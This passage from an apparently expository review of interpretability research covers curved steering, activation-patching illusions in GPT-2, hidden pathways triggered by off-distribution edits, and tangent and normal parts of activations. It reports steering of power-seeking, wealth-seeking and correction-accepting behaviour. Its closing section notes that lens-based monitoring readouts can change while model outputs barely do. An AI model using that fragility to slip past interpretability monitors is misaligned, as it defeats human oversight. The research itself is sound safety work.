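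The method also worked in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 by 5 grid and showed the model sequences of words from a random walk over the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet, and moving along the sheet changed the horizontal and vertical positions separately. In a small model trained to predict video of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguously placed cars.

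All of these concepts have a known order, which the researchers used to fit the curves. They haven't tested the method on traits such as refusal or flattery, where nobody knows what the curve should look like. In the language model, they worked at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where we expect activations to resemble the output probabilities.

#### Steering beliefs about numbers

Steering along a straight line also failed in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment with random numbers. The activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 lie on a curve. Halfway along the straight line between the curve's ends, the model's predictions had the intended mean of 500 but were far too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

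The model's predictions can also spread widely on real inputs, though. When the mean of the numbers in a sequence switched from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's predictions soon moved to the new mean, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. So although the straight line leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100, this alone doesn't show that it leaves the larger surface of all the beliefs the model can hold.

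#### Steering with kernel PCA

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied curved steering to behaviours that have no known order. They ran kernel PCA on the activations, added a steering vector in the space of the resulting components, and found an activation that approximately matched the result. They then added back the part of the original activation that the components had missed. A straight step in the component space becomes a curved one in the original space, with a size and direction that depend on the starting point.

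The first four rows of the table give the largest rise in the probability of choosing the target answer, in percentage points. The last four give the rise in a score out of 100 from another language model:

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
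| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Raval and colleagues write that the curved method consistently outperforms the straight one, but the results in their table are more mixed. On Llama, each method won four of the eight tests, and the straight method was far better for humour and rudeness. On Phi, the curved method won six, lost one and tied one. The straight method barely affected the first four behaviours on Phi, so the curved method's 93-point gain for accepting correction may partly reflect a weak baseline.

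Their evidence that curvature explains the gains is also indirect. They trained variational autoencoders on the activations and divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the latent codes. They interpret ratios well above 1 as evidence of curvature. But they measured the first distance in activation space and the second in latent space, so a flat surface would have a ratio of 2 if the decoder doubled every length.

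A test on artificial data with controlled curvature is more direct. The two methods did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, but on the most strongly curved ones, straight steering strayed about three times as far from the surface as the other method.

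## Changing or reading activations away from the states a model normally reaches

To test whether a direction carries a concept, researchers often edit an activation along it and conclude that the model uses the direction if the output changes as predicted. That conclusion can be wrong if no real input would produce the edited activation, because the edit may change the output through computation that the model doesn't use on real inputs.

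### A false result in a three-number network

Activation patching along a direction uses two runs of the model. We measure the activation's coordinate along the direction in both runs, then change that coordinate in one run to match the other. The part of the activation perpendicular to the direction stays the same.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this procedure misleads. The network turns an input x into three numbers and combines them into an output y:

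(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x. The number h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is inert. The number h₂ would have an effect, but it is zero for every input, so it is *dormant*. Only h₃ carries x to the output. Here is what happens when we run the network on 1 and copy values from a run on 5:

| What we copy | Resulting h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
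|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines the inert number with the dormant one. Its coordinate is 1/√2 in one run and 5/√2 in the other, and the difference comes entirely from h₁. Changing the first run's coordinate to match the second's adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation, and the change in h₂ alters the output. No input produces the resulting activation, (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is always zero and h₁ always equals h₃. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input through the network.

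Multiplying a direction's variance by its squared effect per unit doesn't expose the problem. The false direction has half the variance of x and a squared effect per unit of 2, so the product equals the variance of x, as it does for h₃.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the task from Munigety's study, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers read it. The *MLP layer* between them, a block of neurons, seemed to contribute little. Each MLP layer in the model computes 3,072 neuron activations and compresses them to the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations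 have no effect on the layer's output.

The directions came from *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. Each patch copied values from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. The goal was to shrink the *logit difference*, the correct name's score minus the other name's score. This difference normally averages about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other.

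| What they copied | Change in the logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One trained direction in the MLP layer | −46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | −13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | +8% | 0% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | −140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the later heads ignore | −127.5% | 63.1% |
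| The whole residual stream at that token | −123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Patching one direction in the MLP layer cut the logit difference almost in half, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. The effect of the direction in the residual stream barely depended on its inert part, as expected of a direction that really carries the signal.

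They expect to find such false directions in almost any MLP layer that sits between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. They expect this because the 2,304 or more inert dimensions will usually contain a direction that varies with the signal, and some other direction can always push the output the right way. They found a false direction that worked even after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

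The same argument explains why one method of editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store them. The method changes a model's answer about, for example, the location of the Eiffel Tower by adjusting the weights of a single layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in GPT-2 XL, such an edit is nearly equivalent to patching along one direction, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

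### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and one, Atticus Geiger, also co-authored the conference version of the paper they were replying to, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

One objection is that the tiny network computes x in more than one way. Patching 5 into 1 along three perpendicular directions gives these changes in the output:

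- along h₃: +4
- along (1, 1, 0)/√2: +4
- along (1, −1, 0)/√2: −4

The total is the correct +4, and the network can be described as computing x + x − x. The arithmetic alone doesn't determine which +4 is the real one. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network, where rotating the axes swaps the false direction and h₃. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which they think would make a worse explanation because different components of a model do different jobs.

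Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the inert part of a direction is a bad test, because h₃ itself fails it. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they did not rescale the remainder, whose length is only 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their own code, the output is exactly 5. Their reply states that rescaling would make the gap larger, but it closes the gap. The false direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one of this network's three dimensions is not inert. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain, the test did separate the two trained directions.

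Their strongest objection is that the effect is too small. The direction in the MLP layer flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example if the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, so three components with an effect this size would together be enough to flip the answer.

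The two groups agree on most of the facts. Both found a direction in the residual stream that flips 70% to 75% of answers, and both found little in the MLP layer. They disagree about whether we can learn something about the model from a direction that works only by activating a dormant direction.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a general way to recognise the problem in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the other parts together have the opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP layer, patching one direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%, so the other directions together would have to raise it by about 55%. Makelov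 and colleagues consider it unlikely that strong signals cancel so neatly in layer after layer.

Changing an activation along a trained direction often has a larger effect than copying the entire activation. On the CausalGym benchmark, the typical score for DAS is two to three times the score for copying the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training goal. DAS is usually trained to make the new answer as likely as possible, with no upper limit. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, this goal produced an effect three times as large as replacing the whole input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence unless we compare it with the effect of copying the whole activation.

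### Harmless and harmful departures

Edits can easily push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that the only convex shape such swaps can never leave is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

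They also tested three kinds of edit in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patching with a version of DAS. For each, they measured the average distance the points would have to move to turn the set of edited activations into a set of normal ones. With all three kinds of edit, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of normal activations. Because it compares whole sets, it doesn't measure what share of individual edits left the normal range.

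Moving activations outside their normal range is sometimes harmless. If a later layer doesn't use a direction, an unusual value along it doesn't affect that layer's output. If the layer responds only to a value's sign, changing the value from 2 to 5 has no effect on the output either, even if the change creates a combination of values that never occurs on real inputs.

A departure is harmful if it activates a *hidden pathway*, part of the network that stays silent on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four-number activations (a, b, c, d):

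- Class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).
- One neuron computes a + b − c − d and fires only if the result is positive. It is zero or negative for all four activations, so it never fires.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the neuron's value is 0.5. The network answers "A", as intended, but only because this neuron fires. If we move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the neuron stops firing and the answer is no longer "A". That mixture isn't a real activation either, so an average of real activations can also be abnormal.

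The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, another signal can produce a third answer, "C". A signal of 0.9 is too weak to produce "C" on any real input, but it is strong enough after the edit. Someone who tested the edit only with weaker signals would conclude that it worked perfectly.

Whether leaving the model's normal states is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The edit in this example shows that the network can be pushed into answering "A", but not how it reaches that answer without the edit.

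### Can we detect a success that happened for the wrong reason?

It is hard to check a detector for edits that succeed for the wrong reason, because in a real network nobody knows which edits those are. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts, so the models behaved normally. After each of about 1.4 million edits, they switched the pathways off to see whether the result depended on them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

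Most of the detectors they tested measure how unusual the edited activation is. One is the distance to the nearest normal activation. Another is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures the distance from the average in standard deviations along each principal component:

distance² = Σ (coordinate along component k)² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance along component k. A step of 1 counts as 0.1 standard deviations along a component with variance 100 and as 10 along one with variance 0.01. This treats movement in low-variance directions as suspicious, so it relies on the rule of thumb from the first section. It also ignores curvature. If normal activations lie on a circle, the centre of the circle has a distance of zero and looks like the most normal point of all, although no real activation is there.

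After an edit to the activations, Liu and Chen's detector runs the rest of the model while holding every later neuron within its range on real inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. A variant first moves each later layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to nearby normal activations.

The table covers only edits that produced the intended answer. The scores are the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all four models and both tasks:

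| Detector | The pathway pushes neurons out of their normal range | Every neuron stays in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Holding later neurons in their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, with projection onto nearby activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal activations was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from those that relied on a hidden pathway. Successes that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations, perhaps because a small push through a pathway can change the decision, while a genuine change needs a larger one. Liu and Chen's detector scores high in the middle column partly by construction, because holding neurons in their normal range nearly amounts to switching those pathways off.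 The last column is the more informative test, and no detector passed it reliably.

Training a direction with DAS made the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came through the added pathways when those pathways pushed neurons out of range. The share varied much more on the other task, from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in one setting of Qwen2.5-7B. Training favours whichever pathway is easiest, whether or not the model normally uses it.

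This doesn't show how common natural hidden pathways are. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the "is" or "are" task. When the researchers barred DAS from both the direction it would normally choose and the leading principal component, about 30% of the remaining successes looked suspicious. However, when added pathways kept every neuron in range, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used them, so it would also miss most natural pathways of that kind.

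### Keeping edits close to normal activations

One remedy is *resampling*, which replaces a whole activation with one the model computed on another real input, instead of setting it to zero or adding a vector to it. The replacement is a normal activation, though it may not fit with the activations at other tokens. In Liu and Chen's tests on unmodified models, none of the successes from copying a whole activation relied on out-of-range neurons. But we can't learn which direction matters by copying a whole activation, and copying only part of it brings back the problem of the disc.

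Another remedy is to move the edited activation back towards normal ones. According to Liu and Chen, Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on activations and used it to project steered activations onto the manifold it had learned. This doesn't require knowing the manifold's shape in advance, whereas manifold steering needed an ordered concept such as the days of the week.

Projection may also undo the edit that a researcher wants to test. A diffusion model suppresses directions whose variance is small compared with the noise level, so it could remove a concept that lies along a low-variance direction as if it were an error. Projection also checks only the edited activation, and in Liu and Chen's benchmark the problem was elsewhere.

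Two methods change how the direction is trained:

- Grant and colleagues penalise the distance between an edited activation and the average of real activations that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to normal without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, directions trained this way also worked better on new classes. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not rule one out.
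- Liu and Chen penalise abnormal activity in later layers. On GPT-2's "he" or "she" task, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied on the out-of-range pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the genuine direction, over 90% of the remaining successes still used the pathways.

### The tangent and normal parts of an activation

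The manifold can also help separate different kinds of information within a normal activation. Mackey and colleagues treat each activation as a vector from the origin and split it into a part that runs along the manifold at that point and a part perpendicular to it.

If a concept has its own direction and appears with varying strength, its activations form a straight ray from the origin. The vector from the origin to any of these activations runs along the ray, so it is entirely tangent. If the activations instead form a circle centered on the origin, the vector is a radius, which is perpendicular to the circle, so it is entirely normal. The normal part therefore contains the concepts that the model stores on curves. Having a normal part doesn't put an activation off the manifold, since the model produced that activation.

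Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network trained both to add two numbers *modulo 53* and to rebuild a list of eight numbers, two of them nonzero. Addition modulo 53 works like a clock with 53 hours, so 50 + 10 = 7. The network stored the numbers to be added on two circles, which took up four dimensions, and the list along straight directions. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network still rebuilt the list almost perfectly, but its addition was no better than guessing. When they kept only the normal part, it added correctly but rebuilt the list badly.

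Discarding the normal part as noise would have destroyed one of this network's two abilities. The separation was unusually clean because the circles were almost perfect and centred on the origin. The arrow would usually have both tangent and normal parts if the circle were centred elsewhere or the curve were less regular.

Mackey and colleagues then split the activations of three language models and read each part with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes more likely. The tests looked for words that the model should have in mind but had not written, such as an intermediate step in a calculation or a rhyme for a poem. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the expected word was among the top ten:

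| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 41 | 55 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 21 |

The tangent part contained most of the readable information. In Qwen, removing the normal part improved the reading, as if it had removed noise. Arithmetic was an exception in the other two models. In OLMo, the expected intermediate result had a typical rank of 3 in the normal part, 7 in the whole activation and 26 in the tangent part. This fits the evidence that models store numbers on curves.

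### The tangent and normal parts of the Jacobian lens

These results suggested that a lens built only from tangent directions would work better. The Jacobians behind the full lens also cover changes that no real input would cause. Mackey and colleagues split each Jacobian into its response to tangent changes and its response to normal ones, averaged the two parts separately over many inputs, and read whole activations with each. Here is the percentage of tests in which the expected word was in the top ten:

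| Model | Full lens | Tangent part of the lens | Normal part of the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48 | 19 | 47 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 60 | 37 | 57 |

The normal part of the lens did nearly as well as the full lens, and the tangent part did much worse. So although most of the readable content of an activation is in its tangent part, much of the lens's ability to read that content comes from how the model responds to changes in normal directions.

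Averaging explains much of the difference. In layer 24 of Qwen, the tangent directions made up about 9% of the dimensions but accounted for about 22% of the squared size of the Jacobian at individual inputs. After averaging, their share fell to about 3%, because the tangent directions turn from one input to the next, as they do around a circle, and their contributions partly cancel. The lens therefore loses much of the model's response to the changes that real inputs cause.

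The split into normal and tangent parts also depends on how the activations are scaled, as PCA's ranking does, because rescaling changes which directions are perpendicular. Mackey and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA using Mahalanobis distance, which treats a given change as larger in low-variance directions. The expected word's average rank improved from 33 to 23 for the normal part of the lens and worsened from 93 to 266 for the tangent part.

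The lens's reliance on normal directions matters for anyone who uses it to monitor a model. A model's behaviour on real inputs leaves its response to normal changes largely undetermined, by an argument like the one Anders and colleagues made for image classifiers. Mackey and colleagues showed that such a readout can change while the model's outputs stay almost the same. In ordinary trained models, though, the normal part clearly contains useful information. They suggest this is because training favours simple functions, which tend to behave off the manifold much as they do on it.
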